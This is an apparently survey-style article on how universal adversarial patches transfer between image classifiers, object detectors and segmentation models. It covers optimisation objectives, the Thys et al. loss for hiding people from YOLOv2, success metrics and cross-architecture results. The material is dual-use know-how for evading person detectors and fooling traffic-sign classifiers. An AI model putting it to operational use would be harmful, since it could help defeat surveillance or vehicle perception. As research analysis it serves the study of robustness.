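# Transfer of universal adversarial patches between models, datasets and detectors

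## What a universal patch is and how transfer is measured

An adversarial patch is a confined, fully visible region of an image, optimised to make a computer vision model give a wrong output. A physical patch may be a sticker on a table, a square of cardboard held against the chest or a print on a shirt. A patch is universal when a single pattern works on many images, including ones its maker never saw. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea in its present form. Most earlier attacks used noise perturbations, which are small changes spread over the whole image. People can hardly see them, and the attacker usually has to compute new ones for each image. A universal patch is easy to see, but the attacker can make it without knowing the scene in advance and can post it online for others to print.

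Operators of cars, security cameras and cloud services mostly keep their models private, so an attacker would normally have to make the patch on another model and hope that it also works on the target. This is called transfer, and whether a patch counts as transferring depends a good deal on how one measures it.

### What classifiers and detectors output

An image classifier assigns a picture a probability for each class in a fixed list. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for this task, has 1,000 classes. The classifier's answer is the single most probable class, however many things the picture contains. A patch therefore only has to influence the classifier more than everything else in the picture does. Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put their printed sticker on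 the table, VGG16 changed its label to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

For each object it finds, an object detector outputs a rectangle (the bounding box), a class and a confidence score. YOLOv2, the detector in many early patch experiments, divides the image into cells 32 pixels wide and predicts five candidate boxes per cell. Each box has an "objectness" score (the probability that it contains any object) and a score for every class. An image 416 pixels square yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes. The software discards candidates below a confidence threshold and uses non-maximum suppression to keep only the most confident of several overlapping boxes. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, work in two stages, first proposing regions and then classifying what is in them.

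Most patch attacks on detectors aim to hide a person. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is harder than misleading a classifier. If the patch suppresses one candidate box, non-maximum suppression selects another, so the patch has to suppress at once every candidate that overlaps the person.

### The objective, and one step of the optimisation

Let $p$ be the patch, $x$ an image, $l$ a position and $t$ a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of scale or a change of brightness. The operator $A(p,x,l,t)$ transforms the patch and pastes it over the image at that position. The attacker then looks for

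$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(A(p,x,l,t))\big)\,\big]$$

where $f$ is the model and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the output is the one the attacker wants. For Brown and colleagues, the loss was the negative logarithm of the probability of the target class. The patch is the only variable. The model's weights stay fixed, which turns ordinary training round. The average over images makes the patch universal, and the average over positions and transformations keeps it working when somebody holds it crookedly or in poor light. Brown and colleagues varied position, scale and rotation; later work on detectors added brightness and contrast.

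The best-known loss for hiding people comes from Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, and one step of their procedure shows how the formula works in practice. They first run YOLOv2 on a batch of ordinary photographs to find out where it sees people, so they need no human labels. They rotate the current patch by up to 20 degrees, rescale it, add noise, alter its brightness and contrast, and paste it onto each person. The patched photographs go back through the detector, and the highest objectness score becomes the main term of the loss:

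$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}, \qquad L_{\text{obj}} = \max(p_{\text{obj}_1}, \dots, p_{\text{obj}_n})$$

The term $L_{\text{nps}}$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and $L_{\text{tv}}$ penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. Since every operation from patch to score is differentiable, backpropagation gives the direction in which each patch pixel should change to lower the loss. The optimiser moves the pixels slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch. Lowering only the highest score is enough over many steps, because once it falls, another candidate becomes the highest. Wu and colleagues instead summed a penalty over all candidates whose scores were still near or above the detection threshold.

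How well a patch works depends on which of the detector's scores it attacks. On the INRIA pedestrian photographs, Thys and colleagues' objectness patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision (explained below) from 100% to 25.53%, while a patch that attacked only the class score lowered it to 82.08%. Attacking the class score also tended to make the detector label people as some other class. One patch, made by attacking both scores together, came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues noted that such a patch transfers less well to detectors whose training data lack that class.

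### Two routes to a closed model

Thys and colleagues had YOLOv2's weights and could compute its gradients, so their attack was white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients. The victim is the model under attack, and the surrogate is the model the attacker holds and optimises the patch on.

In a transfer attack, the attacker completes the patch using one or more surrogates, then applies it to the victim without ever having queried the victim. In a query-based search, the attacker instead sends trial images to the victim, reads the output and keeps the changes that help. The search is score-based if the victim returns confidence scores and decision-based if it returns only a final label. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) uses a score-based search to adjust a patch's position, texture and size within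 a fixed query limit.

*T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a method for making transferable patches from a single surrogate, notes that frequent queries may expose the attacker, whereas a transfer attack stays secret but isn't tuned to the victim. Attackers can also combine the two by making a patch on a surrogate and then refining it with queries to the victim. Success then doesn't show how well the patch transfers by itself, because the victim's outputs helped shape it.

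### Measures of success

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the patch produces the intended failure, so it depends on which failure the experimenter intended and which trials count. For a classifier, the aim may be untargeted (any wrong label) or targeted (one chosen label). In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) tested ten ready-made patches on classifiers that had not been used to train them, including some hardened against adversarial attack. The hardened models lost about as much accuracy as ordinary ones, so the patches transferred by the untargeted measure, but there was almost no targeted transfer because these models almost never gave the label the patch was meant to produce.

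Placement makes a comparable difference. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) tested one of those patches, counting only images that the classifier ResNet-50 labels correctly without it, which keeps the model's ordinary mistakes from counting as successes. The patch covered about 5% of the image and succeeded on 39% of images when placed at random, while 84% of images had at least one position where it succeeded.

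Detector studies mostly report mean average precision, or mAP. A detector's box usually counts as matching a true box if their overlap, the area common to both divided by the total area they cover together, is at least 0.5. Precision is the fraction of reported boxes that match, and recall is the fraction of true objects with a match. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and tends to reduce precision. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over classes. When "person" is the only class, mAP equals average precision. The strength of a patch is the drop in mAP, the clean score minus the patched score. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) computed this drop in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection* for patches from 28 detectors, each tested on all 28.

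The score depends on what is treated as ground truth. Thys and colleagues, and later Huang and colleagues, used the detector's own predictions on the unpatched photographs, so the clean score is 100 by construction. This excludes the detector's ordinary errors, but it also counts any false alarm on a clean photograph as a real person. Wu and colleagues' clean scores differ between detectors, and YOLOv2 started at 63.6. A patched score of 45 would be a drop of 55 points on the first scale and 18.6 on the second.

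One measure of transfer is the success rate on the victim divided by the success rate on the surrogate. This ratio shows how much of the effect carries over, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the patch is. A patch that works 30% of the time on the surrogate and 27% on the victim has a ratio of 0.9, while one that drops from 90% to 45% has a ratio of only 0.5 but fools the victim more often. The ratio also ignores which images fail. If a patch fools the surrogate on one half of the images and the victim on the other half, the ratio is 1 even though no individual success transferred. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) avoids this problem with a stricter definition. It measures how often the attack fools the victim, counting only images that both models classify correctly before the attack and on which the attack fools the surrogate. The more common joint rate, the share of images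 on which both models fail, also depends on the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the original attack.

### One patch, several verdicts

A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. A detector finds the person in each of 100 photographs that contain one person each. It is then tested on the same photographs with an adversarial patch pasted on every person's chest, and again with a plain grey square of the same size instead of the patch.

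| Outcome or measure | No patch | Grey square | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the whole person | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Box around head and shoulders only (overlap 0.4) | 0 | 45 | 50 |
| No box | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Success rate, overlap below 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| Success rate, no box on the person | 0% | 5% | 20% |

The patch succeeds 70% of the time under the usual rule. At most 30 people get a matching box, so average precision cannot exceed 30 and mAP drops by at least 70 points. However, a car that brakes for any box on a pedestrian would still brake in 80 cases out of 100. The grey square has no adversarial pattern, but it still counts as a success half the time under the usual rule because covering the chest shrinks the box.

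Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, found the same thing in real data. They proposed a strict success rate that counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true one at all. They compared two older patches made on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN. T-SEA reduced mAP to 53.39 and NAP, a more natural-looking patch, to 65.01, so T-SEA was stronger by that measure. By the strict rate NAP was stronger, with 43.06% against 26.03% for T-SEA and 23.07% for random noise. The strict rate counts an image as a success if any one person in it vanishes, which is easier in a crowd. It also suits the patch that Cao and colleagues designed, since their loss includes the overlap, but this is unlikely to explain the reversal because other people made both of the patches compared.

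An experiment needs a control patch, a grey, white or noise patch of the same size, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the image. In Wu and colleagues' tests, one version of Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 78.7 on clean images, 45.9 with a grey patch and 21.1 with a patch trained on YOLOv2. Covering alone accounts for 32.8 of the 57.6 points lost, so without the control a reader would overestimate the pattern's effect by more than a factor of two.

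Researchers also can't borrow the control from another study. Thys and colleagues measured 94.02% average precision for YOLOv2 under a noise patch, while Huang and colleagues measured 70.67% with the same detector and test photographs. A difference in the size of the pasted patch would explain the gap. Grey patches are not perfectly neutral either. Bayer and colleagues found that all their detectors were particularly sensitive to mid-grey, and suspect this is because training software pads images with that shade. Brown and colleagues used a photograph of a real toaster, which instead controls for whether any picture of the target class would work as well.

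The simplest way to use the control is to subtract the grey square's failure rate from the patch's, which gives the invented patch 20 points (70 minus 50). Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this understates a patch when the grey square itself causes many failures, because the pattern cannot add a failure where the grey square has already caused one. They count only images on which the detector still finds the person under the grey square. If the 30 images on which it finds the person under the patch are all among the 50 on which it does so under the grey square, the patch breaks 20 of those 50, or 40%. This seems the fairest figure for the pattern's own contribution, though an attacker would care more about the total, since covering part of the person also helps the attack.

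### What changes between making a patch and using it

The victim may have a different architecture from the surrogate, with another arrangement of layers or another form of output. It may share the surrogate's architecture and differ only in its weights, as when someone retrains the same network from scratch. Its training data may come from another source. The patch may be on a different class of object, such as a bus instead of a person. The model may receive the printed patch through a camera with its own lens and exposure. A finished product also adds software around the model, such as thresholds, resizing and trackers that link boxes from frame to frame. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvSerial* that surveillance systems feed detections into tracking and behavioural analysis, so an attacker has to keep the person hidden over many consecutive frames.

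Researchers say an attack "transfers" if it still works after any of these changes, often without saying which one they made. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) complained that many experiments give attacker and victim the same dataset and even the same architecture. They tested eight combinations, varying whether the two sides matched in the source of their training data, their architecture and the balance between classes. Their attacks altered images in ways other than adding patches. Mismatches in each of the three factors reduced the attacks' effectiveness by a non-negligible amount.

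Patch studies seldom vary so much at once. Bayer and colleagues' 28 detectors differ in architecture and size, but all were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, so the study cannot show what happens when the victim's training data change. The term "cross-dataset" also has two meanings. Huang and colleagues use it for testing a patch on new photographs, while Alecci and colleagues use it for attacking a victim trained on different data. Wu and colleagues tested both, trying COCO-made patches on other photographs and against detectors trained on a separate collection, Pascal VOC.

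## Why a patch made on one model might fool another

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the patch without using the victim model, so if the patch also fools the victim, the surrogate and the victim must have something in common. Most of the theory about what they share comes from work on noise perturbations, and researchers have tested only parts of it on patches.

### Shared features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models trained on similar data come to rely on the same fragile patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change an attacker may make:

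$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so a classifier also learns useful features that are not robust, which an attacker can manipulate to fool it.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and added faint noise to each training image until a standard classifier assigned it to a wrong class. They chose the wrong class by a fixed rule based on the true one, then relabelled the image with it. To a person, every new label looks mistaken. Yet a new classifier trained on these images got 43.7% of ordinary test photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Because of the fixed rule,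 the visible content of the images steered the new classifier towards wrong answers, so whatever it learned correctly must have come from the noise.

To connect this with transfer, they made such a collection using the classifier ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled most often. Five data points are weak evidence of a correlation, but they also cite a consistent result from the researcher Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that do not transfer and found that a classifier could not learn anything useful from them. That result also means an attack can succeed on one model without altering any shared feature.

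The discussion so far concerns faint noise. The set $\Delta$ is different for a patch, which may change a few pixels completely. Fur texture, for example, survives faint noise, but a patch can contain fur. Patches may therefore exploit features that count as robust in the noise setting, and different models probably share more of those. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) made universal patches covering about 2% of the image, many of which showed fur, eyes or the overall shape of the target class. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that even non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones.

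But recognisable content can't be the whole explanation. Brown and colleagues' photograph of a real toaster fooled classifiers much less often than their optimised patch did. If patches worked by showing every model the features of the target class, the hardened classifiers that Pintor and colleagues tested should have given the target label fairly often, but they almost never did.

### Gradient alignment

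Sharing features is a matter of degree, and Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a way to measure it. Let $\hat{\ell}$ be the surrogate's loss on an image and $\ell$ the victim's, where a higher loss means a worse answer. (The attacker raises the loss here, whereas the patch objective given earlier was written so that the attacker lowers it.) If the attacker may change the image by a total length of at most $\varepsilon$, and the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the best change points along the surrogate's gradient. Applying the same change to the victim raises its loss by

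$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|} = \varepsilon \cdot \underbrace{\|\nabla \ell\|}_{S} \cdot \underbrace{\cos\theta}_{R}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. $S$ is a property of the victim alone and measures how sharply its loss reacts to small changes in the image. $R$, the gradient alignment, is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. An attacker with full access to the victim would get $\varepsilon S$, so $R$ is the fraction of the white-box effect that carries over.

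Demontis and colleagues also consider $V$, the variance of the surrogate's loss across retrainings on fresh samples of the same data. A model with a high $V$ has a loss surface with bumps that move each time it is retrained. An attack that climbs one of these bumps may not raise the victim's loss, because the victim may have no bump in the same place. Simpler models, which regularisation prevents from fitting every detail of their data, have smoother loss surfaces and so should make better surrogates.

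They tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, training surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 digits. The models included support vector machines, logistic classifiers and small neural networks, each in a simpler and a more complex version. Gradient alignment correlated with the share of the white-box effect that transferred. Attacks made on the simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even when those surrogates had a fifth of the training data. A test on Android malware gave similar results. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) also found, by regression, that gradient similarity and the curvature of the loss predict how well noise perturbations transfer.

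None of these experiments used patches, and the derivation fits patches less well. It assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the whole change, which is reasonable for faint noise but doubtful when a patch replaces every pixel it covers. For a universal patch, the relevant gradients would also be averaged over many images and positions and include only the pixels inside the patch. Two models could have similar gradients on whole photographs but different averages within the patch.

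### Overfitting to the surrogate

Huang and colleagues compare making a patch to training a model, and support the comparison with a standard bound on generalisation error. The surrogate model stays fixed while the patch changes, so the surrogate is part of the training data, along with the images. An attacker with one surrogate therefore has only one example of a model to train the patch on. The patch can come to depend on that surrogate's quirks, just as a model can memorise its training images.

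A patch can overfit its training images as well as the model it was trained on, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. When Karmon and colleagues made a patch for a single image and position, moving it by one pixel was enough to restore the original label. Varying the images and positions during training removed that dependence. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that patches made for a single image hardly transfer to other images or other models. A universal patch works across images, but it may still overfit the surrogate model if it was trained on only that one.

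A toy linear example shows the benefit and the limits of adding surrogate models. Suppose each model scores a patch by a weighted sum of its pixels, and the attacker wants the highest score for a patch of fixed length. Model $i$ has weights $w_i = s + n_i$, where $s$ is shared by all models and $n_i$ is specific to model $i$. The $n_i$ are independent, with expected squared length $\sigma^2$. When the patch has many pixels, they are almost perpendicular to $s$ and to each other.

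The best patch against $M$ surrogates points along the average of their weights. Averaging leaves $s$ intact and shrinks the squared length of the private part to $\sigma^2/M$. The expected alignment with a new model, meaning the cosine of the angle between the patch and that model's weights, is then approximately

$$\frac{|s|^2}{\sqrt{\left(|s|^2+\sigma^2/M\right)\left(|s|^2+\sigma^2\right)}}$$

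The table uses $|s|^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 3$, so that most of each model is private.

| Surrogates $M$ | Alignment with the surrogates | Alignment with a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A patch made on one surrogate fits that surrogate perfectly, but on a new model it has only a quarter of the effect of a patch made for that model. Adding surrogates makes the patch worse on each of them and better on the new model, as expected when overfitting declines. The gains diminish quickly: going from one surrogate to four adds 0.13 to that fraction, and going from four to sixteen adds 0.08. The fraction cannot exceed 0.5 because the surrogates carry no information about the part of the new model that is unique to it.

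The example assumes that the surrogates are independent, which favors the attacker. If they are instead all close relatives, and two-thirds of $\sigma^2$ is common to them but absent from the victim, averaging cannot remove that part. The ceiling then falls to $1/\sqrt{3 \times 4} \approx 0.29$, hardly better than a single surrogate. In that case, an attacker would do better to add a different kind of surrogate than more of the same kind.

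The victim's output changes only if the push is large enough to cross a decision threshold, so an alignment of 0.25 does not mean a 25% success rate. The same alignment could produce almost no failures with a small patch and many with a large one.

### How much real models share

Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, found that training on the same street scenes was not enough to make patches transfer well between models. Their seven models perform semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as "road" or "fence" to every pixel. All seven were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of driving images. The team made a patch for each model and measured mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes.

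The patches worked on unseen images. The one made on BiSeNetV2 lowered that model's score to 0.299, compared with 0.684 under a random-noise patch. But when patches were tested on other models, the largest drop relative to random noise across all 42 pairings was 0.0023. It came from a patch made on PIDNet-M and tested on PIDNet-S, a smaller network from the same family, and was less than 3% of the drop that PIDNet-S's own patch caused. Segmentation may be an unusually hard case because the patch has to change the labels of many separate pixels, but the result shows that shared data alone does not guarantee transfer.

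Similar architecture sometimes seems to help a patch transfer. *TPatch* (2024), which studies patches that take effect only when the attacker triggers them, reports an average transfer success of 86% between the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, compared with 49% between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. We would expect this gap if related designs learn more of the same features, although the PIDNet case shows that belonging to the same family does not guarantee transfer.

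Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, measured the overlap more directly. They study vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When they predicted the victim's image features from the surrogate's with a single linear map, the map explained about 65% of the variance. They then assumed that the victim's features equal the surrogate's multiplied by a matrix $A$, plus a remainder that the patch changes by at most $\varepsilon_E$. If the patch shifts the surrogate's features by $\Delta z$ and the victim's by $\Delta g$, it follows that

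$$\|\Delta g\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\| - \varepsilon_E$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any direction. With invented values of $\sigma_{\min}=0.5$ and $\varepsilon_E=2$, a surrogate shift of 10 guarantees a victim shift of at least 3, and a surrogate shift of 4 guarantees nothing.

This applies the shared-feature argument to patches, but the guarantee is weaker than it looks. Lu and colleagues support the argument with near-perfect correlations between the best-matched directions in the two feature spaces, but the bound depends on the worst-matched direction. If the models share only a low-dimensional subspace, as Lu and colleagues suggest, $\sigma_{\min}$ could be close to zero. A shift in features also doesn't necessarily cause a wrong movement. The measurements make transfer plausible for these models, but the inequality doesn't show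 how large the effect will be.

### Salience

Brown and colleagues explained their patch differently. They argued that because each ImageNet photograph has only one correct label, a classifier learns to pick out the most salient item, and a patch fools it by being far more salient than any real object. They expected a detector or segmentation model to label a toaster patch "toaster" and treat the rest of the picture normally.

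Karmon and colleagues tested the salience claim on universal patches. For 2,800 patched images, they computed which pixels would have to change to restore the right label or remove the wrong one, then found the patch-sized window with the most activity. Depending on the method, this window overlapped the actual patch in 0.13% to 5.4% of cases. A randomly placed window would overlap a patch in the corner 2% to 3% of the time, so most of these results are below chance. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) likewise describes universal patches that mislead both the classifier and Grad-CAM, a tool that highlights the image regions behind a decision.

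However, such gradients show where a change would most easily reverse the decision, which may not be where the decision came from. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead examines the features inside the network. Near its end, ResNet-50 averages a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image, before choosing a class. One very long vector can dominate that average. Yu and colleagues estimated that, for 99.2% of the images they tested, a patch could succeed only by changing at least one vector by at least 2.2 times the average length of the clean vectors.

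They then capped the length of the vectors. ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to about 59%, even though the attacker made the patch with the cap in place. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 73.3%. This is good evidence, independent of the gradients, that patches dominate the computation. Transformers, which weigh image regions by comparing "query" and "key" vectors, have a similar weakness. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) describes how a patch can raise the match between its key and the queries from other regions, which draws attention away from the real content.

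Salience in this sense explains how a small patch can outweigh a large object, but it explains much less about transfer. Many classifiers average their features, so many have the same weakness. A patch still transfers only if the victim responds to its particular pattern with a long vector pointing towards a wrong class, which depends on the features the victim shares with the surrogate. Yu and colleagues tested only white-box attacks, so their results don't show whether this happens.

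### Transfer in one direction only

Gradient alignment is the same in both directions because the angle between two gradients does not depend on which model is the surrogate. The total damage can still differ because $S$ depends on the victim. Dividing the damage from a patch made on the surrogate by the damage from a patch made on the victim cancels $S$, so the linear theory predicts the same ratio in both directions.

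Detector patches do not fit this prediction. In Huang and colleagues' tests of Thys and colleagues' method, with the effect of a grey square subtracted, a patch made on Faster R-CNN had 85% of the effect on YOLOv3 that YOLOv3's own patch had. A patch made on YOLOv3 had 19% of the effect on Faster R-CNN that Faster R-CNN's own patch had. Faster R-CNN's own patch lowered its mAP to 8.62, so the gap is not simply due to Faster R-CNN being harder to attack. Part of the gap may arise because mAP does not change in proportion to the loss, or because a patch is too large a change for the linear approximation. Faster R-CNN may also have a smoother loss surface, which would make it a better surrogate. Demontis and colleagues' $V$ cannot be used to test this, because they caution that it is comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

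## Patches made on image classifiers: cross-model tests

Brown and colleagues ran the first cross-model test of a universal patch in 2017. They used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. All five are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. In the black-box test, they trained one "toaster" patch on four of the classifiers and tried it on the fifth. Researchers still use this leave-one-out design. *CAAP* (2026), a paper on palmprint recognition, holds out each of seven networks in turn.

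Brown and colleagues compared the result with those of patches tested on the same models they were trained on, and with their control, a photograph of a real toaster, which did much worse. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions in 400 random photographs and counted how often the classifier answered "toaster". With 400 photographs, the measured success rate could be off by up to about five percentage points either way. They plotted success against the share of the image that the patch covered, and found that the patch had to be fairly large to work reliably on the held-out model. They contrast this with an attack that fools a classifier on most CIFAR-10 images by changing a single pixel, or 0.1% of the image. However, that attack is white-box, works on one image at a time and counts any wrong label as a success, so the contrast does not show how much of the extra size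 is needed for transfer.

The test is also weak evidence about unfamiliar models. Brown and colleagues do not name the classifier they held out. VGG16 and VGG19 differ mainly in depth, so if one of them was held out, the surrogates included a very similar model. They also tried a printed patch on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app, and it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They had not restricted the patch to printable colours, so printing may have weakened the effect as much as the unknown model did.

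### ImageNet-Patch

Pintor and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale. Their surrogates were AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, and they made ten patches, each for a different target label, such as "banana", "sock" or "soap dispenser". In the notation used earlier, with $t$ now covering both rotation and position, each patch solves

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{20} \mathcal{L}\big(f_m(A(p,x_j,t)),\, y^{*}\big)\Big]$$

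where $f_m$ is one of the three surrogates, $x_j$ one of 20 training photographs and $y^{*}$ the target label. The loss is the same one that Brown and colleagues used.

The procedure starts from random pixels. In each round, it pastes the patch onto each of the 20 photographs, drawing a new random rotation of up to 22.5 degrees and a new random shift of up to 68 pixels from the centre each time. For each photograph, it computes the gradient for all three surrogates and adds them with equal weight. It updates the patch once at the end of each round and stops after 5,000 rounds. The patch is always 50 by 50 pixels on a 224 by 224 pixel image, or about 5% of the area.

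Pintor and colleagues then pasted each patch into 5,000 other photographs and ran the resulting images through 127 classifiers, including the three surrogates. They give detailed figures for 15 models in five groups of three. They describe all 15 as unseen, but one group consists of the surrogates, so 12 are held out. The table below averages the three models in each group. "Hardened" models were adversarially trained against noise perturbations, "augmented" models were trained on artificially altered images, and "more data" models were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains.

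| Group | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy, patch | Points lost | Target label ranked first | Target label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 61.3% | 16.5% | 44.8 | 43.2% | 70.3% |
| Standard | 71.0% | 47.4% | 23.6 | 7.1% | 24.2% |
| Hardened | 60.0% | 45.5% | 14.5 | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Augmented | 67.3% | 43.9% | 23.4 | 5.0% | 16.4% |
| More data | 79.5% | 66.9% | 12.6 | 4.7% | 21.6% |

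The patches caused 53% as much accuracy loss on the standard models as on the surrogates, but only 16% as much targeted success. The last column shows that the target label was among the five most probable labels for about a quarter of the images, compared with 0.5% for a label picked at random from 1,000. The patches therefore did shift the standard models' predictions toward the target label, but usually not enough to rank it first.

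The results for the hardened models are harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues describe these models' loss of accuracy as similar to that of the standard group, but the hardened models clearly lost less, both in points (14.5 against 23.6) and as a share of starting accuracy (24% against 33%). Their top five predictions seldom included the target label. Much of their accuracy loss may therefore come from the patch covering 5% of the picture, as any patch of that size would.

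Pintor and colleagues tested random patches as a control, although their table does not list the accuracies. They found that, across models, clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy under a random patch and 0.85 with accuracy under the optimised patches. Covering part of the image seems to lower each model's accuracy by about as much as its clean accuracy would predict, while the optimised patterns lower accuracy more for some models than for others.

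For example, one of the augmented models lost 37.5 points, more than any other held-out model in the table. Its creator, Zhang, adds smoothing filters to existing architectures, and its clean accuracy of 56.6% is almost the same as AlexNet's 56.2%. It is probably a modified AlexNet, in which case it was hardly an unfamiliar target. The other two augmented models lost 16.3 points on average.

The choice of surrogates may also make transfer look weaker than it could be, since an attacker today could train on better models. AlexNet dates from 2012 and SqueezeNet was designed to be tiny, so neither has much in common with a large modern classifier. The patches were not especially strong on the surrogates either, where targeted success ranged from 25.6% on AlexNet to 61.0% on SqueezeNet.

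### Convolutional networks and transformers

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested Pintor and colleagues' ten patches on ten classifiers, this time including two transformers. The five convolutional networks not used to make the patches lost between 22 and 36 points of accuracy. The transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, lost 2.4 and 2.0 points and predicted the target label less than 1% of the time.

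Clean accuracy does not explain this gap. ResNet-50 starts at 82.70%, close to ViT-B/16's 85.10%, yet loses 21.85 points. Transformers are also vulnerable to patches made directly on them. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) used Brown and colleagues' method on two Swin transformers, and the patches produced the target label on 99.8% of images with one and 97.9% with the other. The comparison is not exact, because those patches covered 14% of the image, almost three times as much as Pintor and colleagues' patches. Still, the most likely explanation for the gap is that all three of Pintor and colleagues' surrogates are convolutional and the patterns rely on features that transformers use less. Shekhar and colleagues also found that patches transfer poorly between convolutional networks and transformers, but their patches barely transferred between any two models, so that result is weak evidence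 about architecture.

In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) applied a method developed for convolutional detectors to four transformers that sort images into "person" and "not a person". They optimised a separate patch for each transformer, which made the attack white-box, and report success rates of 40.04% to 99.97%. They make the more optimistic claim that patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they carried over only the method. Their one example of a patch moving between models is a single photograph, in which a patch made for one version of ViT lowered another version's confidence in "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%.

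Even among convolutional networks, transferred patches produce the target label far less often than patches built by querying the victim model. Pintor and colleagues' patches did so on 11.74% of Kumar and Agarwal's images with VGG-16. Universal patches of the same size, built by querying the victim with the method in *Sparse-RS* (2020), did so 70.8% of the time on a VGG network. The target labels and photographs differed, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main reason. A 50-pixel patch is large enough to control such a network's output, so the transferred patches must have done worse mostly because they were made on other models.

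### Traffic signs and hidden patches

Two attacks from 2025 give further evidence on how architecture affects transfer. Both produce a new pattern for each image, so their success rates do not apply directly to universal patches.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) attacked traffic-sign classifiers in *The Outline of Deception*. They confined the patch to a thin ring along the sign's edge, covering less than 10% of the image on average, because large stickers over a sign's number or arrow would alarm drivers. A generator network fills in the ring, and is trained to make the classifier give wrong answers while avoiding colours and textures that stand out. They trained four classifiers on the same collection of signs: MobileNetV3, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and Gtsrb-CNN. They then tested patched images that had fooled each classifier on the other three.

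The highest transfer rate was 74.0%, with no special measures to encourage transfer. Only images that fooled the surrogate (the classifier a patch was made for) were tested on the victim model, so the rate is a share of those images. The patches reached peak success rates of 80% to 92% on their surrogates, so 74% would correspond to roughly 59% to 68% of all images, plus any that fooled the victim but not the surrogate.

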